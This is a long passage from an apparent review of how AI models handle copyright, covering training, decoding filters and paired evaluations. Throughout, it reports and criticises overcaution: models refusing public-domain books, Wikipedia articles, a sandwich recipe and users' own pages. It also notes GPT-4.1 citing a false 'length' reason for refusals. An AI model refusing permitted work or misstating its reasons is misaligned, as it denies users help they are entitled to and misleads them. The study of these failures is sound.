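*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six companies against three sets of published rules: 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from Google's rules for the Sparrow chatbot. For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented situations to test it and turned them into prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the models' answers, including their own, followed the statements.

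Ahmed and colleagues focused on whether a company's model follows the company's rules, as judged by that same company's model. This is a low standard, and none of the three companies met it comfortably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64% on Google's. For GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's rules, the paper gives 74% in its results and 79% in its introduction. The "compliance gaps of up to 20%" in its abstract are differences between companies' scores, not measures of how far a model fell short of its own company's rules.

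The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures aren't failure rates for everyday use. Comparisons between companies are also shaky. Google's rules date from 2022, before Gemini existed, so a low score doesn't show that Gemini breaks promises Google made about it. The judges also differed in strictness, and the GPT and Gemini judges slightly favoured their own answers on their own companies' rules. Newer models didn't reliably do better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules more closely than its successor, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's, so a developer can't assume that a new model will follow a rule just because the previous one did.

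Ahmed and colleagues looked closely at OpenAI's rule that a refusal should consist of a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't comply. GPT models mostly followed it. Claude models did badly because their refusals were long and sometimes judgemental, although they did better than GPT models on OpenAI's rules as a whole. Users don't need a lecture on piracy, but a second sentence explaining what the assistant could do with a pasted lyric is useful. A model that added one could score lower on this rule.

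The same problem would affect an audit of the creators' rule. The judges received each statement with examples of good and bad answers, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the precise wording could change the results greatly. A judge can learn from OpenAI's examples that printing a whole protected song is wrong, but not that refusing to quote a single line is also wrong, so a model that refused every request involving a lyric might score full marks.

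## Training models to answer in part

A developer's written rules affect a model mainly through training, and the simplest way to train on them is to label each request "comply" or "refuse". A model trained this way gets plenty of practice at answering in full and declining, but none at giving partial answers, such as summarising a chapter it shouldn't reproduce.

### A hard boundary

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows that when a model is trained either to refuse or to comply, a small change in the wording of a borderline request can decide which it does. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second began "Tell me how to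 light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 declined in one sentence.

This happens because developers label the request rather than the answer. Suppose a developer labels "Print chapter three" as a request to refuse and "What happens in chapter three?" as one to fulfil. A user then asks for "everything that happens in chapter three, in detail". The model has learned only to fulfil or refuse, so it may give her a 1,500-word retelling or nothing, depending on which labelled request hers resembles more.

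### How refusal spreads

Models trained to refuse harmful requests also often refuse harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program written in the programming language Python.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces how training a model to refuse forbidden requests can lead it to refuse harmless ones. A forbidden request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. One example asks for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Training a model to refuse this request teaches it to associate refusal with burglary, but also with filing cabinets, offices and "explain the steps". The researchers call these harmless associations refusal triggers.

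To test the idea, they removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. The burglar's question, for example, became a question about opening a filing cabinet legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed declined about 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it declined all of them, as well as 96% of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details. When ordinary instructions with helpful answers received four-fifths of the weight in training, it still declined 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 45% of the loose paraphrases.

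Xue and colleagues found that the choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. They compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 examples built from refusal triggers, each paired with a helpful answer.

| Training of the Llama 3 model | School maths questions refused | Database questions refused | Harmful requests not refused, on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.8% | 86% |
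| Refusals plus 22,000 general examples | 96% | 99% | 1% |
| Refusals plus 248 matched examples | 1% | 5% | 8% |

The model had refused 96% of school maths questions. The matched examples nearly eliminated these refusals but also made the model somewhat easier to misuse. On another set of harmless questions, it still refused 21%, compared with 5% before any training. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have counted a good partial answer that began with an apology as a refusal.

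None of their requests concerned copyright, but the same thing could easily happen with requests that do. Suppose the training data includes a refusal to print the full lyrics of a hit song for a choir. The model may learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of the request, such as the song's title, the choir and the word "lyrics", and later decline to explain how to arrange the song for four voices. The obvious remedy is to pair every refused request about a song with several answered ones about the same song.

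The wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a training set into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that followed it. They then trained small models on different versions of the set. A Llama model trained on both parts properly answered only 39% of harmless questions that looked dangerous. It declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on the reasons alone, it answered 71%. When the reasons named the specific action ("counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this behaviour is illegal"), it answered 80%.

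Dropping the stock sentence made the model slightly more likely to fulfil harmful requests. The share it fulfilled stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Dropping the sentence could also leave users unsure whether the model has declined, and an assistant ought to disclose what it has withheld. Kim and Kim tested a useful compromise. They moved the stock sentence to the end of the refusal, which raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%. A developer could therefore write training answers that begin with the summary and end with "I've summarised the chapter instead of reproducing it."

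### Safe completion, step by step

OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its account for general readers, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, concedes that a model "can be safe if it refuses everything", so the researchers wanted a method that also rewarded helpfulness. The method has two stages.

The first is supervised training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Every request in the training set belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written policy. The researchers attach the policy to the request and tell a reasoning model to consult it. That model reasons through the request and writes an answer, and a second model, which also has the policy, helps filter out unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the requests and train a new model on the remaining examples, so that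 it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

The examples show three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance and leaves out restricted details
- a refusal with a redirection, when even a partial answer would break the policy

In one example of the last kind, a user asks whether he can pay for gum and walk out with a pair of earbuds in his bag. The model declines to advise him on stealing and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

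The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI uses two reward models, each of which gives a score from 0 to 1. One scores safety: 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and something in between for a minor one. The other scores helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two:

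reward = helpfulness × safety

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives a completely unsafe answer zero, however helpful it is. If the scores were added instead, a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe answer would score 1.0, almost as much as a harmless but nearly useless refusal at 1.1.

An answer can score as helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's underlying goal with a clear explanation or a good alternative. Crediting indirect help means that "I can't print the lyrics, but the band's website has them" scores higher than "I can't help with that." Without that credit, every refusal would score close to zero, and training would not reward the model for writing a good one.

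OpenAI also had to change the policy that the safety scores enforce, because the model can't learn partial answers from the reward unless the policy permits them. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, the model refused requests that sounded like requests for criminal advice. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a crime materially easier, so the model may give a general overview of how car thieves work but not a usable method.

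Some later researchers have kept the old boundary between requests a model answers and requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. That would produce better redirections, but it wouldn't help a user whose request deserved a partial answer.

### The comparison with refusal training

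Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a controlled experiment, using two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two models that people actually used, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. GPT-5 was newer and more capable, however, so its safety training can't account for all of its improvement over o3.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every request four times. A reasoning model sorted the requests into benign, malicious and dual-use (the user's intent was unclear). It also judged whether each answer followed the policy and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

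In the controlled experiment, safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer and left the safety of other answers about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful.

A model can gain a point or two on malicious requests by refusing more constructively, without giving any more partial answers. On the grader's scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a helpful alternative scores 3. The large gain on these requests is therefore weaker evidence for graded compliance than the smaller gains on dual-use requests.

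OpenAI also recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. These reviewers didn't know which model had written which answer, and they judged safety by their own standards instead of the company's policy.

| Human ratings | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which this answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

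Safe completion also made the remaining mistakes less serious. The reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers in the controlled experiment, and to half as many from GPT-5 as from o3. In a separate test of 620 requests related to dangerous biology, the automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. One would expect this from a penalty that grows with the severity of the violation. The same effect would be valuable for copyright, where quoting one line too many is a much smaller mistake than printing the whole song.

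These results don't show how safe completion affects answers about songs or other protected works, which the study did not test. Two-thirds of the requests concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned sexual content, hate, or sensitive information.

### The reward for one chapter

We can still work out what the reward would train the model to do. Suppose a user asks for all of chapter three of a recent novel, and the model tries three answers. The scores are illustrative.

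| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Thematic summary | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The summary gets by far the highest reward, so training makes summaries more likely. But the full text gets twice the reward of the refusal, so a model that never tried a summary during training would learn to print the chapter. To prevent that, the safety score for the full text has to be below 0.1. A developer who regards copying a chapter as a serious violation should set that score to 0, as OpenAI does for severe violations of its policies.

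The result depends on the grader that assigns the safety scores. Suppose the grader has learned from its policy that protected novels are off limits, and gives 0 to any answer based on one. The full text and the summary then both earn 0, while the bare refusal still earns 0.10, so the model learns to refuse. The formula hasn't changed, and the developer may believe it is training the model to give partial answers.

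A smaller grading error can do nearly as much damage. Suppose the model also generates a response that redirects the user to the public library, which scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.40. If the grader is only unsure whether the summary is safe and gives it a safety score of 0.5, the summary earns 0.35, less than the redirection. Credit for indirect help is meant to improve refusals, but here it has also made it easier for a refusal to earn more than a partial answer.

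Random grading mistakes are less harmful than consistent ones. If the grader wrongly gives 0 to a random share of summaries and scores the rest correctly, summaries still earn more reward on average than the redirection until that share reaches about 43%. But if the grader always marks down summaries of novels and never those of news articles, the model learns to refuse every request about a novel, even if the grader's overall error rate is low.

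Graders can also be too lenient. One that doesn't recognise a little-known poem will treat a memorised copy as original writing and give it full marks for helpfulness and safety. Training would then protect famous authors better than obscure ones. A program that searches for matching text would help, but only if its database includes the poem.

An overly strict grader is a particular concern because the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked partial answers below refusals. A developer can check for this before training by giving the grader a few hundred summaries of fiction and news that copyright lawyers consider acceptable, and counting how many it marks as unsafe.

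### What does not carry over to copyright

OpenAI's main change was to judge the text of the answer instead of the user's intent. This suits dangerous knowledge, such as bomb instructions, because most of the danger is in the text and doesn't depend on where the user is. It suits copyright less well, because whether copying a text is lawful can depend on the country and on whether someone has a licence. For example, reproducing the first chapter of *Siddhartha* in German can be lawful in Chicago but infringing in Munich.

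The reward models in OpenAI's method score only the request and the final answer. Their scores can't reflect whether the developer had licensed a newspaper article, or whether the text came from a search or from the model's memory, unless the training data includes those facts. A developer could add them and train on matched examples, such as the same request for *Siddhartha* from a user in Chicago, a user in Munich and a user whose location is unknown, each with its own best answer. Otherwise the model can only learn an average of the three answers, which is wrong for at least two of the users.

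Questions about explosives and the news also need different kinds of partial answer. Detail is dangerous in an answer about explosives, but an answer about a news article can include the facts and omit only the reporter's wording. A model that has learned to be vague whenever a request seems sensitive would omit those facts unnecessarily.

It is also less clear what the safety score should measure. In OpenAI's method, a score between 0 and 1 means a minor violation of a policy that the company wrote. For copyright, 0.2 could mean an extract that definitely infringes, but only slightly, or a large extract with a one-in-five chance of being lawful. The developer has to choose between these meanings because the two cases call for different treatment. A small infringement does limited harm every time, while providing large extracts of uncertain legality may turn out to have been harmless in every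 conversation or in none.

The law can also change after a model is trained. Because the researchers remove the policy from the requests before training on them, the rules are stored in the model's weights, and changing them may require retraining. On 1 January 2027, American copyright will expire in books published in 1931, including Pearl S. Buck's *The Good Earth*. A model that learned in 2026 to withhold the book's text could keep doing so for as long as people used the model. A ruling by Judge Lee on mash-ups would cause the same problem, with less notice.

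Developers can avoid much of this by dividing the work between training and the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Training can teach skills that don't depend on the current law, such as summarising a scene without echoing its sentences or stating what an answer leaves out. Dates, licences and word limits can go in the instructions, where the developer can edit them in an afternoon.

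### A copyright-refusal feature

Researchers can sometimes find the part of a model's internal activity that corresponds to a particular habit. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found activity corresponding to refusals on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Bricken works at Anthropic, and Jiralerspong was a fellow there.

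A crosscoder is a program that breaks the internal activity of two models into a list of features, which are patterns that often match a recognisable topic or behaviour. Researchers designed one to pick out features that occur in only one of the two models. When they used it to compare OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, they found a feature in the OpenAI model that they hadn't known to look for. It is associated with text in which an assistant declines to reproduce song lyrics and other creative works.

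They then changed the feature's strength while the model was answering. Weakening it made the model less likely to refuse 30 requests for well-known lyrics, scenes and passages, but the model mostly invented the words. Its "lyrics" to a Taylor Swift song were entirely made up. The feature controls whether the model refuses, but has little effect on whether it remembers the text. One of the 30 requests deserved a full answer because it asked for the first line of *The Great Gatsby*, which has been out of copyright in the United States since 2021.

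The more revealing test used 30 harmless questions, such as how to fold a paper aeroplane and what the capital of France is. Claude Opus 4.1 rated each answer from 1 (helpful) to 5 (extreme refusal). As Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the feature, GPT-OSS-20B began to refuse harmless requests, and its answers became less coherent. For example, it declined to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe because of copyright concerns. Strengthening the corresponding pattern in the DeepSeek model had almost no effect.

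A slight increase produced something more like needless caution. When asked how photosynthesis works, the model generated reasoning about whether the explanation was "presumably copyrighted text" and concluded that a summary would be allowed. It then explained photosynthesis normally, so a user who saw only the answer wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

The researchers turned the feature up artificially, so the sandwich example doesn't show that ordinary users get such refusals. They make no claim about what kind of training produced the feature. But the experiment shows that a model can refuse on copyright grounds when no protected work is involved. That fits the account of refusal triggers, in which models come to associate refusal with things other than the reason for refusing. Developers could measure how active the feature is on ordinary requests about books and songs. High activity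 on questions such as "Who wrote this?" would suggest that training had made the model too inclined to refuse.

### Checks while the model writes

Developers can also leave the model as it is and control the text it produces. The most direct method is to look for copied passages and rewrite them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, built a system called BloomScrub that does this in a loop:

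1. The model writes an answer.
2. A program compares it with an index of protected texts and marks every matching passage.
3. If any match is longer than a set limit, a second model rewrites the answer, with the matching passages listed in its instructions.
4. The program checks the new version, and the loop repeats if necessary.
5. If a long match remains after several attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

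The index is a Bloom filter, a compact record of a large collection of text. It sometimes reports false matches, but it never misses a real match of at least the length it was built to detect.

Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on two collections of news articles, using a model they had trained on those articles and then asked to continue them. Without protection, about a fifth of the model's answers contained a copied passage of more than 100 characters, compared with at most 0.1% with BloomScrub. At a stricter limit of 50 characters, 10.9% of answers on one collection and 5.6% on the other still contained a match, and refusing in those cases reduced both figures to zero. The model answered factual questions about the articles almost exactly as well as before, which is encouraging because it should keep the facts.

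Some of the remaining matches were harmless. For example, the name "Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is longer than 50 characters and cannot be shortened without making it wrong. The rewriting model often left such names unchanged, so a system that refused whenever a match remained would sometimes refuse only because the answer contained a long name.

Quotations are a harder problem. The line "The ferry took my brother out and brought the fog back home" is about 60 characters long. A student who needs it for her essay would get it intact under a 100-character limit, but under a 50-character limit the system would try to reword it, and she might then misquote it. A better system would treat an attributed quotation within a discussion differently from an unmarked copy, perhaps by shortening the quotation instead of rewording it.

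Rewriting also removes only the copying that the program can detect. A paraphrase that follows a novel scene by scene passes the check, even though a court might well find it infringing, and the researchers call such copying an open problem. The loop could even turn a plain copy into a close paraphrase, which is harder to spot and not much safer. Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, try to catch paraphrases too, by finding the internal activity associated with protected text and limiting it as the model writes.

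The main advantage of an index is that a developer can change it without retraining anything. If a publisher grants a licence, the developer can remove its books from the index that day. The developer can also remove *The Good Earth* for the United States on New Year's Day, when its copyright there expires, and keep it in the index wherever copyright continues.

A newer method, described in *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need a list of protected works. It runs a large model trained on all sorts of text, some of it protected, alongside a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to pieces of words). When the two models' probabilities are similar, the system mostly follows the large one. If the large model gives a very high probability to a word that the small one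 rates as unlikely, the large model may be reproducing text from its training data, so the system shifts the probabilities towards the small model's.

For example, suppose the large model gives the next word of a memorised sentence a probability of 98% and the small model gives it 2%. The system combines the two by a weighted geometric mean. If the choice is simplified to this word or any other, the probability falls to 50% with equal weights and to 12.5% with three-quarters of the weight on the small model. The reduction compounds over a passage, so the chance of reproducing ten such words in a row is about 82% for the large model alone but about 0.1% with equal weights.

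The system sets the weights with a budget, which limits how far the whole answer may depart from what the small model would write. Words on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the system saves the unused part for later. Copying tends to begin early in an answer, so the system starts with a smaller budget when the prompt looks like the opening of a memorised book.

He and colleagues tested this on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured how much more the large model copied than the small one, and looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the difference. With one pair of models, the best of these settings scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.0 for the small model alone. In a separate test of short biographies, 53% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 9% for the small model and 44% for the best rival method. Writing took about 1.1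 times as long. Instructing the large model not to reproduce copyrighted material hardly reduced copying.

The method should interfere little with *Pride and Prejudice*, since the small model can also learn from public-domain books. It may work less well when a student pastes in a famous lyric and asks for a translation. The system could treat the pasted words as the start of a memorised text and rely on the much weaker model, making the translation worse. The budget's mathematical guarantee covers only closeness to the small model. The researchers say that infringement depends on context, which no measure of overlap can settle.

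These checks remain useful even for a model that has learned to give good partial answers. Liu and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can bring memorised text back, because training a model to withhold the text doesn't remove it. So a company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't rely on the original training alone, and should keep checking what the customised versions write.

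## Testing for copying and overrefusal together

A model can get a perfect score on a test that measures only copying by refusing every request, and it can pass a test that measures only overrefusal by printing whatever anyone asks for. Evaluators can avoid both problems with a paired test, which includes both protected texts and texts that anyone may reproduce, and reports a separate error rate for each.

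Suppose an evaluator picks 100 novels still in copyright and 100 in the public domain, and asks three models for the first chapter of each. Model A always refuses, and Model B always prints the chapter. Model C tries to tell the two groups apart, but prints 6 of the copyrighted chapters and refuses 9 of the public-domain ones.

| Model | Protected chapters copied | Free chapters refused | All mistakes |
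|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 100 of 200 |
| B | 100% | 0% | 100 of 200 |
| C | 6% | 9% | 15 of 200 |

Model A beats Model C on copying alone, but on both halves together it does no better than a model that refuses at random. Any model that ignores copyright status has two error rates that add up to 100%. For example, if it refuses 70% of requests of both kinds, it wrongly refuses 70% of the free chapters and wrongly prints 30% of the protected ones. A simple measure of whether a model can tell the groups apart is therefore its refusal rate on protected texts minus its refusal rate on free ones. This difference is zero for Models A and B and 85 percentage points for Model C (94 minus 9).

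The two error rates should stay separate in the results, because users don't request free and protected chapters in equal numbers. If 9,000 out of 10,000 users want free chapters, Model C wrongly refuses 810 of them and copies only 60 protected chapters. A hundred texts per group is also a small sample, so six copies in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%.

### Twenty protected books and twenty free ones

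Mueller and colleagues ran a paired test in early 2024 with 40 popular books, 20 protected by copyright and 20 in the public domain. They sent seven chat models 1,147 prompts asking for as much of the original text as possible, and repeated this up to 30 times. A program then looked for copied passages longer than the German threshold of 160 characters. It allowed for a changed word if the two words before it matched, so that it would still catch copies with American spelling or from a different edition. The program found 52.5% more copied passages this way than with exact matching.

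They then divided the amount each model copied from protected books by the amount it copied from free ones. Across all prompts, GPT-4 reproduced an average of about 775 characters from each protected book and 33,034 from each free one, a ratio of 0.023. GPT-3.5 had the same ratio, with averages of about 62 and 2,716 characters.

In samples of the answers that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4 had refused 19% of the requests for free books and GPT-3.5 had refused 91%. OpenAI had updated both models between June and November 2023. After the updates, GPT-3.5 copied 98% less from protected books and GPT-4 copied 77% less, so someone who tested only for copying from protected books would have preferred the GPT-3.5 update. But GPT-3.5 also copied 89% less from free books, compared with 42% less for GPT-4.

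The ratio also doesn't separate a model's restraint from what it remembers. The lowest ratio, 0.022, belonged to Alpaca, a small model that never mentioned copyright in its answers and mostly invented its quotations from both copyrighted and public-domain books. Famous old books appear all over the web, so a small model may remember a little Dickens and hardly any J. K. Rowling.

### Claude 3, GPT-4o and Gemini

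In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a larger collection of 50 protected books, 100 free books, 100 protected song lyrics and 100 free poems. They either asked the model for a text directly (for instance, the first 100 words of a book) or gave it the first 50 words of the text with no instruction. A program counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize".

The table compares refusal rates for books in the two studies. The gaps are calculated from the published rates.

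| Study | Model | Protected books refused | Free books refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 19% | 55 |
| Mueller and colleagues | Llama 2 | 44% | 12% | 33 |
| Mueller and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 91% | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 47 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | −17 |

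Liu and colleagues call Claude 3 overprotective, and the table supports them. Claude 3 refused requests for public-domain books as often as for copyrighted ones, and it refused 81% of requests for public-domain poems. In one answer it withheld the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Dickens published in 1859, as "copyrighted material". Gemini 1.5 Pro refused some public-domain books and no copyrighted ones, the reverse of what an assistant should do.

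The researchers considered GPT-4o the most balanced of the commercial models, but its refusals depended on how they asked. It refused 98% of direct requests for protected books and none of the prompts that gave it only the opening words. GPT-3.5, which had refused nearly all requests for free books in the earlier study, refused only 3.5% of them here. The researchers may have used a later version, and they asked for 100 words where Mueller and colleagues had asked for as much as possible. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the model version and type of prompt tested.

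Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are no longer a sound basis for choosing an assistant, but they still show what people can miss by relying on a single score.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave state-of-the-art AI agents commercial jobs, such as building a website or designing merchandise, that they could do with either public-domain or copyrighted content. The agents sometimes chose copyrighted works even though free alternatives were available. Among open-weight models, violations became more common when the user had certain preferences or the agent was under simulated time pressure. Offering a choice between works is a good way to keep agents from scoring well by refusing, because an agent that uses neither hasn't finished the job. But it doesn't test requests for which no substitute will do, such as a student asking for four lines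 of a particular song.

*CopyShield* (2026) controls for differences in how well models remember texts by getting them to memorise five public-domain novels almost perfectly, then treating those novels as if they were protected. Every defence against copying is therefore tested on text the model is known to remember, and anyone can publish the test without infringing copyright. The researchers also checked whether the models could still answer factual questions about the books. One defence trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, including 400 pairs about such questions. The researchers think that without those pairs, the training would probably have suppressed factual answers along with the copying. They haven't shown that the results carry over to novels still in copyright, and a model that recognised one of the five as being in the public domain would be right to reproduce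 it.

### Copying a plot without its words

All the tests so far check only for copied wording, so the close paraphrase of Nora's chapter, in which she pushes her key into the flour and levels it with a spoon, would pass. American courts have never limited copyright to copied wording. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the court explained that otherwise a plagiarist "would escape by immaterial variations".

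Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, quote that decision and try to measure the copying of events and characters. Their method has four steps:

1. They take a study guide's summary of each of 118 protected novels, and GPT-4 lists about 20 important events from it.
2. They give the model being tested the beginning of a story based on one of those events and ask it to write an original story.
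3. A smaller language model checks which of the listed events appear in the new story, and a program looks for the names of the novel's characters, ignoring any that were in the prompt.
4. A story counts as copying events if it contains more than five of them, and as copying characters if it contains more than three.

Measured against human judgements, the automatic name check was very accurate. The automatic event check found 87% of the events that human readers found, but according to those readers, about a third of the events it reported weren't there. The threshold of five makes a single false report less serious but doesn't remove the problem.

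To test for word-for-word copying, researchers gave models 200 words from a copyrighted book and compared the continuation with the book's next 50 words. They also asked factual questions about the books to see whether a model that copied less had become less useful.

| Model | Copied wording | Copied events | Copied characters | Factual questions (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
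| The same model with copied phrases blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| The same model trained as an assistant | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 41.9 |

The filter in the second row stops the model whenever its next word would complete a phrase from a protected text. It removed nearly all copied wording but had almost no effect on copied plots. GPT-4 Turbo copied less wording than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters. Developers who measured only wording would have recorded an improvement in both cases.

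Training Llama 3 as an assistant reduced all three kinds of copying, but it also lowered the model's score on factual questions by a quarter. Chen and colleagues had no public-domain novels for comparison, so these results don't show whether the trained model became more careful with protected plots or less likely to discuss novels in general.

Their method suits requests for original stories, where repeated events suggest copying. It would give the wrong result for summaries, because a user who asks what happens in chapter three wants the events, and a better summary contains more of them. An evaluator could instead list each chapter's main events and small inventions separately, and count how many of each a response contains. Suppose Nora's chapter has 5 main events and 20 small inventions, such as the key in the flour. The two-sentence synopsis might contain 2 events and no inventions,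 the scene-by-scene retelling 5 and 12, and the close paraphrase 5 and 19. A good short summary could contain nearly as many events as the retelling, so the evaluator would need to count inventions to tell them apart.

For a news article, the second list should contain features of how the story is told, such as opening and closing with the swimmer, and leave out the facts.

### Copyright notices in pictures

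A user may also photograph a page and ask the model to do something with it, in which case it doesn't matter whether the model has memorized the text. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* tested this on 12 models with 50,000 combinations of request and image, using extracts from books, news articles, lyrics and software documentation. The requests were to repeat the text, extract a sentence, paraphrase it or translate it. Some of the extracts came with a copyright notice, either in the image or in the accompanying text.

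They also built a tool called CopyGuard, which works alongside a model:

1. It reads the text in the image and looks for a copyright notice.
2. If there is none, it searches the web for the source and asks another model whether the work is still protected.
3. It judges whether the request could infringe copyright and, if so, suggests a safer one, such as a summary.
4. If the text is protected and the request is risky, it warns the model before it answers.

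The table shows refusal rates for three of the models. The last two columns are averages over all four kinds of request.

| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate | Average with a detailed notice in the text | Average with CopyGuard and no notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 53% | 8% | 95% | 73% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 28% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 62% |

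Without a notice or CopyGuard, the averages were 62% for GPT-4o, 7% for Claude and 1% for Gemini. A detailed notice therefore helped somewhat with GPT-4o and Claude and barely affected Gemini. The same notice inside the image made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

The researchers count every refusal in the table as a success, which is hard to accept. A student who photographs a page of her own textbook and asks for the first sentence, one of the requests they tested, should get it. OpenAI's rules at the time told its models to transform text that users supply. She should normally get a literal translation for private study too, but GPT-4o refused requests for literal translation 95% of the time. Some of the low refusal rates for Claude and Gemini may be good behaviour that the study records as failure. A system that has retrieved the same page from behind a paywall is in a different position,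 but the study doesn't score the two situations separately.

CopyGuard has the same fault. Its instructions give a request to "rephrase the paragraph" in simpler terms as an example of a risky one, and suggest asking for the main ideas instead. This would frustrate an English learner who has the paragraph in front of her and can't follow it.

The researchers tested for overrefusal with 80 requests about free texts and 80 harmless requests about protected ones, such as requests for summaries, and CopyGuard led to no refusals. But zero refusals out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, and the published table covers only one small model, which hadn't refused any of these requests without CopyGuard either. The harmless requests also didn't include paraphrases or translations of protected texts, so the test couldn't detect the most likely kind of overrefusal.

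### Refusing to repeat Wikipedia

Evaluators can also test for overrefusal with text that anyone may reuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a system that repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia articles. The researchers wanted to see which social topics the models avoided, but the models mentioned copyright in some of their refusals. GPT-4.1, for example, declined to reproduce one article because of "its length and copyright policies". The best answer would have been the article with a credit line.

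Overall, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The researchers don't say how many of these refusals cited copyright, and a count might not mean much, because the reasons the models gave were unreliable. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals. It refused to repeat an article about the persecution of Uyghurs because of its length, but the researchers recorded more than 380 instances in which it repeated a longer article.

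The fall from 3.9% to 1.2% may also overstate GPT-5's improvement. The researchers counted only explicit refusals and error messages, not answers that summarised the article, removed parts of it or stopped halfway. They found that newer models increasingly gave such answers. Some of GPT-5's apparent progress could therefore come from giving incomplete answers instead of refusing, as one might expect after safe completion training.

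In a small follow-up experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 100 times to repeat the article "Abortion". It refused openly 88 times and avoided the task in some other way 12 times, so it never provided the article even though its explicit refusal rate was 88%. It also refused 75 of 100 requests to repeat an article on anti-abortion movements, which it had not refused before. Sending each request only once could therefore easily give the wrong result for a borderline text.

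### How automatic judges misfile partial answers

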